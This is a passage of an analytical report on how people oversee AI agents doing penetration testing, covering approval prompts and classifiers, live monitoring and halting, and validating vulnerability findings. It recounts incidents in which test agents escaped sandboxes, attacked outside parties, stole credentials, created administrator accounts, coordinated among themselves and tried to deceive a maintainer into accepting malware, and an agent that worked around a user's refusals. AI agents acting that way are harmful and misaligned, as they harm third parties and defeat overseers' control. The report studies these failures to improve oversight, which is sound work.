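Her approval should cover only the exact code she reviewed. Hossain and colleagues' system ties each approval to the details the reviewer saw, so a changed action needs a new decision. This could become a burden in exploit development, where agents often revise their code after a failed attempt and each revision would need another review. The firm can avoid most of these reviews by letting the agent revise freely on the isolated copy and sending the reviewer only the version meant for the live system.

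## Does approving each action before it runs reduce harm?

An exploit that has passed review can still do harm if it runs at a bad moment or the target has changed since the review. Execution approval gives someone a final chance to refuse, for example if they know that last night's backup failed.

Most of the evidence about approving each action comes from coding agents, which ask their users before running a command or deleting a file. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in use as of April and found that 15 asked users to approve individual actions while the agent worked.

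### 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic has since moved away from having users approve each action. In August it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier screens the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so users see far fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the evidence behind the change.

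Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. A classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

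The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Research on repeated warnings would predict this drop. However, testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with, so fatigue may not explain all of it.

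Anthropic's figures also show how far the testers and the classifier overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

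The 89.6% figure applies only if the person and the classifier can each stop a command on their own. The result would be much worse if the person could overrule the classifier. If the testers had reviewed the 937 commands the classifier blocked, and decided as they did in the experiment, they would have let 800 of them run. People would presumably be more careful with a command that came with a warning, but they would have to be much more careful to avoid approving most of the commands the classifier had blocked.

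After blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The user then has to judge requests from an agent that has just tried several things it should not have done, possibly at the end of a long session. If no user is present, Claude Code shuts the agent down instead, which is safer for exploit work.

### What a 97% approval rate means

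Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. They may well do so, but if 1% of requests are harmful, even a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A rate of 97% could belong to any of these three reviewers, who each see 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
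|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything, and is a little too strict | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| About as good as Anthropic's testers | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |
| Refuses only harmless requests | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

Only planted requests can tell these reviewers apart. Anthropic's experiment used them, so its 13.6% is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97%.

Users treat plans differently from individual actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they evidently read at least some of them. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so this rate does not measure how often they catch something harmful.

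In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was almost as high (61%) among developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote. It was higher among people who were aware of security or privacy problems involving agents than among those who were not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported closer review less often for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. High stakes alone may therefore not be enough to make security testers read their approval prompts.

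By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approval prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Zhong and colleagues found the same habit in their reports of mishandled files, and note that the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, approval prompts can reach at most 75% of them. At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, about 90% of harmful actions would still go ahead (1 − 0.75 × 0.136 = 0.90). This estimate is rough because it combines experimental results with data from real usage, but a firm would be unwise to rely on a check that missed anywhere near that many.

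### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

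These figures are less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall, since three times 2.4% is 7.2%.

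All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes. Its testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 82% of those who answered questions about permissions said they were more willing to grant them in a controlled environment. Some of Anthropic's testers may have approved the dangerous command for that reason.

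Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these problems would have to be severe to reverse it. It is less clear how well the result applies to exploit work. A professional whose main job is to approve attacks might read requests more carefully than someone trying to finish a coding task. But she would also see alarming commands all day, so a harmful one would stand out less.

### What the classifier misses

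The 89% applies to commands that Anthropic chose because they were clearly dangerous. The classifier did less well in other tests. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a test on 52 real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In a later test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

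In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the 52-case set, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up some work without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. This weakness would matter more in a penetration test, because nearly everything the clinics' agent does would look dangerous in an ordinary coding project. The classifier would have to judge actions almost entirely by what the clinics had authorised. The low rate of false blocks probably would not carry over to a penetration test.

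A classifier can also miss harm that is not visible in the command. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the 682 tasks where an obvious approach would cause damage, and in 62.7% of another 102 tasks where the damage would come from a program started by a harmless-looking command.

The researchers then replaced the classifier with their own system, which first runs each command in a sandbox and shows a separate model what happened. With everything else unchanged, including the models, harm fell to 10.0% on the first set and 6.9% on the second. Anthropic's classifier model might have done better than the model substituted for it. But these results fit the evidence on payload review, where people also made better decisions when they had more information about an action.

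Anthropic's classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot influence its decision. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and the tools' output made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Human reviewers could also judge actions without seeing the agent's explanations.

### Asking less often

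If people stop reading after 50 prompts, a firm could send fewer by asking for approval of a whole plan before the agent starts, much as European authorities approve a red team's attack plan. The reviewer reads the plan once, while she is fresh, and can consider how the steps fit together. But the plan is based on what the agent expects before it has seen the target. If the clinics' agent plans to test the booking form and then finds a way into the server behind it, approval of the plan should not cover the server. The plan therefore needs to specify which discoveries require a new decision.

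Another option is to require approval only for the most dangerous actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which fixed rules block some actions, allow low-risk ones, and leave the rest for a person to decide. The rules sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Categories that are too broad block safe work, and ones that are too fine take a lot of time to maintain. In exploit work, copying real patients' records has to count as irreversible.

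In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. Only 48% said they generally read permission requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

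Asking for approval less often probably helps, but not enough by itself. Suppose 80 of every 100 harmful actions are irreversible, and the reviewer sees only those. If she refuses 17% of them, as the testers did early in their sessions, about 86 of the 100 harmful actions still go ahead (1 − 0.8 × 0.17 ≈ 0.86). If she reviews all 100 and refuses 5%, 95 go ahead. To do much better, she would also need better evidence about each request.

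Some tools reduce approval prompts by learning from the user's past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because people may have clicked "allow" out of tiredness or deadline pressure. A program that always predicted approval would match Claude Code users' decisions 97% of the time, but it would allow every harmful action.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One practitioner told the researchers about refusing several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and finished the job another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new method complied with the earlier refusals. Agents are supposed to look for alternatives, and these are often fine. But if the clinics' reviewer refuses a command because it would delete appointments, she needs a way to forbid deleting them by any method, preferably through a rule that the harness enforces.

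### Rules written in advance

Users could also write such rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

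One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the actions that an AI model had flagged. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

| | Approved every action | Decided on flagged actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
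| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked overreaching actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between rule-writers and the group with the AI screen was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups felt about equally in control.

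The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under this system, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to review them, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks needed.

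People who review a classifier's flags can approve actions it was right to flag. In the group with the AI screen, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. People then approved 46% of the overreaching actions. If the system had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three necessary actions.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. The participants also had no real money or privacy at stake, and they were entitled to change their minds about their own affairs. A tester, however, cannot approve out-of-scope actions on the clinics' behalf, so "ask" is a poor rule for anything the clinics have ruled out. The rules of engagement already contain the equivalent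 of "never" rules, which the testing firm can put into the harness.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action runs unless the user cancels it. This could suit a harmless scan, but it would be a bad idea for an exploit, which would run even if the reviewer had left her desk.

### Where sellers place the approval

Companies that sell penetration-testing agents disagree about when a person should approve an agent's actions. Terra Security's *The Human Behind the Machine* argues that step-by-step approval turns the operator into a "click-through gate". Terra's agents work on their own within set limits, and a named expert approves intrusive attacks. Strobes offers a stricter mode in which no exploit payload runs without an operator's approval. Strobes promises in its documentation that high-impact or irreversible actions always need sign-off, and that the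 platform logs every approval and rejection.

Other sellers put more weight on decisions made before the test. According to Synack's *The Role of Agentic AI in Penetration Testing*, the company has a person set the permitted targets, forbidden actions and stopping conditions, and leaves high-risk actions to people. SecureLayer7 describes autonomous testing as a system that receives its authorisation and safety limits first, then runs with no human in the loop.

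Amazon's cloud business takes a similar approach with an agent for "autonomous penetration testing" that it released in March (AWS, 2026). According to AWS's security guidance, customers must first prove that they control the target's web address, for example by adding a code to its domain records, and the network blocks requests to sites outside the permitted ones. Customers can also exclude categories of risk, from a list AWS provides, before the test begins. Proof of control would stop a customer from testing a stranger's website, but it would not show that the customer owns everything behind the address.

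In BreachLock's *Why Autonomous Penetration Testing with Human-Verified Results Brings Confidence to Offensive Security*, an analyst confirms the agent's findings after it has finished and before they go into the report. This can remove false alarms, but by then any damage to a live target has already happened.

These descriptions come from the companies selling the products. Terra Security and Strobes at least put the person where a refusal could prevent harm. Only tests with planted requests that should be refused, or a record of real incidents, could show whether their approvers refuse the right ones.

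### The case for keeping a person

Wang and colleagues argue that agents cannot be made safe without people, however good the models become. Some decisions depend on facts nobody has told the model, such as what the user would consider too risky. Users can also state what they want more reliably than a model can infer it.

This is a good argument for asking people, but not necessarily for asking them before every action. A classifier can't take the clinics' vaccination day into account unless someone supplies that information. The clinics could do so in advance by listing the hours when the agent may touch the live website, and the harness could enforce the list. Approval at the last moment is more useful for events that nobody could have listed, such as a power cut that morning, but only if the approver knows about them. An employee of the testing firm in another city may have no more information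 about the waiting rooms than the classifier does.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a model guarding another model may share its weaknesses. Text on a malicious web page that misleads the agent might also mislead the classifier. Anthropic tries to prevent this by hiding such text from its classifier. A human reviewer is a different kind of check, so her mistakes should be more independent of the agent's. But people do not necessarily catch what a classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

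They took the popularity of human approval as evidence that companies had found it more reliable than automation. That evidence has weakened since April, because one of the best-known systems on their list now uses a classifier by default.

Accountability is another reason to have a person approve each action. Terra Security says that a named human tester is responsible for every intrusive action, which gives a client someone to question when a test goes wrong. An expert quoted by TechTarget adds that this person must be able to stop the work without being penalized, because otherwise nobody will stop it. But if a tester faces hundreds of prompts a day, holding her responsible for each one mostly gives the company someone to blame.

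Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and running an exploit against the clinics' live server surely belongs in that category. On the live system, the approver should be able to refuse an action that the classifier has allowed, but she should not be able to release a blocked action with a click. Someone would first have to change the rule that blocked it, with time to check whether the clinics had agreed to the action.

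## Can a person watching a run stop it in time?

Once an agent is running, it carries on unless somebody stops it. How much it does after its first harmful action depends on its speed and on three delays:

further actions = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to halt)

An agent that takes three actions a minute will take 180 more for every hour that nobody stops it. In July 2026, two organisations with expert security staff found that agents in their own tests were attacking outsiders. Both took far longer to notice the problem than to stop it. Two weeks before the problem was at its worst, one of them had decided that it didn't need to stop anything.

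### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new AI models for, among other things, how much they could help with cyberattacks. In late July it ran seven models through hacking challenges on two practice networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safety classifiers to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

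On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from one of the test machines. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. The response was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. The alarm came from AISI's general network monitoring, which detected an unusual pattern of outbound data rather than the attack on an outside party. Without that traffic, staff might have learned of the problem only from the transcripts or a victim's complaint. AISI accepts that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing it. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and admits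 that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, apparently in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. Someone watching only a later run would not have known where the accounts and messages came from, and stopping the first run would not have removed them.

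### Why the maintainer's check held

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and tried to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The maintainer had an advantage over anyone supervising the run. A proposed change does nothing until a maintainer accepts it, so doubt, delay or absence would have kept the code out, whereas inattention at AISI let the agent continue. The maintainer could also read the proposed code directly, had full authority to reject it and faced no deadlines except those the agent tried to create.

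Other people could also see the proposal. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical paper in which another person publicly warns that the change contains malware. AISI also mentions a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. It is unclear how much any of this influenced the maintainer.

AISI still called the margin between failure and success narrow in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. That seems right, since one refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse. If 95% of them would reject such a change, an agent that approached 20 projects would still have about a 64% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The maintainer was also a stranger who had not agreed to take part in the test, so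 AISI can hardly count this refusal as part of its own oversight.

### 22 seconds per action

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a vulnerability. Some of the agents got out of their isolated environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to look for them. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and took credentials, source code and some private data. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

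Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of 2.7 a minute. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about the last two and a half days of that period. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or 5.3 a minute.

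Someone reading every action would have had an average of 22 seconds for each, and 11 seconds on 11 July. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers judging office tasks took a median of 33 seconds with the most helpful screen. They would also have had to keep reading for 108 hours. Experiments cited by Bainbridge suggest that people can concentrate on a quiet display for about half an hour. If so, watching the whole run would have taken 216 half-hour shifts.

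Grouping related actions helps. Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would have given a watcher roughly a minute for each. But it did this after the attack, when it had the whole record. The actions also came from agents in separate runs that shared credentials and methods, so a person assigned to one run would have seen only part of the attack.

The agents also did little that would attract attention. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). It was mostly finding out what it could do. A supervisor who waits for a server to crash could miss an intruder that avoids crashing it.

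Hugging Face's defenders did not try to read everything either. The company reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a language model sorts its security alerts, and that a combination of these alerts exposed the break-in. Other AI agents then worked through the log in hours, a job that would usually take days. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

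### Warnings without a stop

Hugging Face was not the first to receive a warning. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts it. The technical report by OpenAI (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | What OpenAI staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
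| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it |
| 5 July | A shared service had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and security evaluations resumed on 7 July |
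| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

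On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the alarm worked and a person looked into it, but they made the wrong decision. The mistake is understandable because the agents were taking a hacking test and the alert was about something that looked like hacking. The same thing can happen in any penetration test, where the testers cause most security alerts and the defenders get used to dismissing them. An alert that an agent has contacted a system outside its scope is much harder to dismiss.

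The delay on 19 July also gave agents time to do harm. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. By then, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's stores and taken full control of a machine outside their own container. One of them had solved its assigned challenge at 17:34.

### More than a day's notice

OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI states in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day before" the models breached Hugging Face. The attack averaged about 3,900 actions a day.

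The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. One described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token as "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so this was an easier test than catching something new. Paging staff also doesn't stop a run. After the alert in June, staff had much more than a day to act, and they let the run continue.

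OpenAI already used these monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. They did not cover the evaluations in which the agents broke out, so their accuracy made no difference there. The company now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. TechSpot reports an estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

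A company that cannot watch every run equally closely could reasonably start with agents that have gone hours without progress. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in this messaging. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

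### A supervised test on a live network

Some agents stay within bounds on a live network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe a Stanford-led experiment on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and people were using them at the time. Ten professional testers each spent up to ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. The researchers gave the same task to several existing agents and to ARTEMIS, their own system, in which one AI supervisor directs a changing group of sub-agents.

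One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, outscoring nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. It cost $59 an hour, about as much as a human tester. Another version cost $18 an hour, but only six of its 11 findings were valid.

A member of the research team watched every agent session live and could stop the agent at once by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. These observers were computer science students with some security experience, and the university's IT department had trained them. Someone from that department also watched the network. The observers' written criteria for stopping an agent covered contact with any system not on the approved list, and anything that might cause an outage, lock people out of their accounts or permanently destroy data.

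Lin and colleagues observed no out-of-scope or unsafe activity and describe no case in which an observer ended a session. In the interventions they do report, the IT staff, who knew about the test, manually approved flagged actions that the university's defences would otherwise have blocked.

The arrangement was sensible, particularly because the student could see what the agent was trying to do and the IT department could see what was happening to the network. That made them less likely to both miss a problem. The clinics could do the same cheaply by asking whoever runs their booking system to watch it during the test and giving that person the testing firm's number.

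But nobody needed to stop a run, so we learn little about whether the observers would have done so in time. ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents working at once, which is a lot for one student to follow. There were also few runs. Of the eight agent set-ups in the main comparison, two refused the task and one stalled early. If each of the other five had been as likely to misbehave as a run at AISI (10 in 122), there would still have been about a 65% chance that all five stayed within bounds. The models were also older and probably less persistent than those that caused trouble in July.

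### An alert and someone who can act on it

The experience of AISI and OpenAI suggests that a workable way to stop a run starts with an automatic alert, because nobody can read actions at this speed for days. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run.

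Under these rules, a run should pause when nobody is sure, whereas the run on 27 June continued. However, the two half hours could still add up to an hour, enough time for about 160 actions at the average speed of the Hugging Face attack or 320 at its peak. That can be too long. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package in Anthropic's tests, 15 systems ran it before the registry removed it less than an hour later.

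For a clear breach, such as contact with a system outside the scope, it would therefore be better for software to halt the run first and ask a person afterwards. A mistaken halt would usually waste a few hours of testing. The person could then review the evidence and decide, without hurrying, whether to restart. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

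The alert also has to reach a named person who is allowed to stop the run without asking anyone else. Professional red teams already agree on such a contact before they start. OpenAI is now setting out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests this was not clear enough before. The students watching ARTEMIS had the authority to stop a run from the beginning, although they were probably the most junior people involved.

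### A halt that somebody has tested

In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. By November it had a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. At the average speed of the Hugging Face attack, an agent would take one or two more actions in that time.

This is a big improvement, but the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. A faster halt on 19 July would not have shortened the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs, or undone what the agents had already changed. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts its models had created, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there. A complete halt therefore includes cutting the network connection, cancelling any passwords the agent may have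 obtained and checking for programs it has left running elsewhere.

Somebody also needs a complete list of what to stop. On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. Six days later, they found another version still in use and shut it down.

Stopping a run can also do damage. If the clinics' agent has locked the appointments table, ending its program might leave the table locked. The testing firm should know in advance how to restore the website and have someone available to do it.

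A firm can measure the whole delay with a drill. It could put a harmless decoy machine outside the agreed scope, have a test agent contact it, and time how long the agent takes to stop all activity. The drill should be run without warning the person on call, and at least once at a weekend. OpenAI is adding decoys and automatic probes of its defences, but it has not published how long its staff take to respond to them. The time from the first forbidden action to the halt would be more informative than the 35-second figure.

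*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July that would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order. The paper also notes that the bill's duty to report incidents applies only outside red-teaming and other structured testing. Both of July's incidents happened during tests, so the developers might not have had to report either. A shutdown order is also useful only once someone knows that a model needs to be stopped.

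### Records out of the agent's reach

An agent's own record cannot be the only evidence of what it did, partly because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used, and matched them against its own platform's logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face also established who was responsible from their separate records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

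Good records help even when live supervision has failed. When Anthropic searched its past runs, it found break-ins that nobody had noticed. But the records have to survive the incident. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, but an intruder who controls the monitoring may be able to disable alerts as well as damage the records.

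Each log entry should therefore go, as soon as it is written, to a system that the agent's machine can add to but not read or change. The halt control should be equally separate from that machine. In the clinics' test, the firm could send a second copy of the logs straight to the clinics, so they would not have to rely on the firm's account if something went wrong.

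## What does human validation add before a flaw is disclosed?

After a run, the testing firm has a list of claimed flaws and exploits for some of them. A person should check these claims before the firm sends them to the clinics or to the maker of their booking software. This validation mostly protects the maintainer who has to read the report, while target confirmation and execution approval protect the owner of the system under attack.

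### From a finding to a fix

The reviewer first reproduces the flaw on a clean copy of the software. She then checks for duplicates, because the project may have already fixed the bug or received it under another description. Duplicates are a particular problem with AI because many copies of one model can search the same code and describe the same bug in different words. Next, she judges how severe the flaw is and writes a private report. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, and the technical details come out later so that users have time to install the patch.

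Several people have access to the exploit during this process. The finder has it from the start, the reviewer needs it to reproduce the flaw, and the maintainer receives at least the steps for triggering the flaw. In Anthropic's programme for open-source software, a finding that goes through outside review reaches at least Anthropic, one of six security firms and the project itself.

Until the disclosure period ends, the public sees little more than a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can later check that the published details match it. This prevents Anthropic from changing its claims unnoticed, though it doesn't protect the exploit from theft.

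### 37,966 candidates

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the programme. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that one of its models produced. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* and cover only Claude Mythos Preview. The November figures cover all Claude models, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

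| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws as far as Anthropic knew.

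By November the firms had rejected 367 findings, or 5.8%. That is a good record for the models, but the reports are less useful than it suggests, because Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if it duplicates another or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The programme also prioritises the flaws that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates.

The type of flaw probably helps too. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, partly because a standard tool detects them reliably when the program runs. When they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all were real. With such bugs, software has largely established whether the flaw exists before a person looks at it. But the clinics' booking form shows one patient's record to another without crashing, so no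 tool flags it, and the reviewer has to know which records each patient is supposed to see.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) directly to maintainers without the outside check, with a warning on its dashboard that they may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, but this is still a large change from April, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors validated every report before it went out. They also promised to announce any loosening of human review in advance. Anthropic's current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still describes its reports as generally reviewed and confirmed by a human researcher. That could be accurate if Anthropic's own staff read most of the 3,225, but the dashboard gives no figure for this. Maintainers can therefore learn little from the 94.2% about most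 of the reports they get.

Duplicates got through as well. Three of the November totals were lower than October's, mainly because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers had presumably investigated the same bug twice.

### Agreement about severity

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. Their ratings therefore differed from the model's on roughly 22 reports, and by two or more levels on about four of those. Given the sample size, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 93%.

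The contractors could have agreed with the model's ratings even if those ratings were wrong. If they saw the model's rating before choosing their own, some of the agreement may be automation bias. Agreement is also more likely when most of the flaws deserve the same rating. For example, if 170 of the 198 flaws were truly high severity, a program that rated everything "high" would have matched a perfect reviewer 86% of the time. The actual ratings may well have been concentrated near the top of the scale, because Anthropic was sending its most severe findings for validation.

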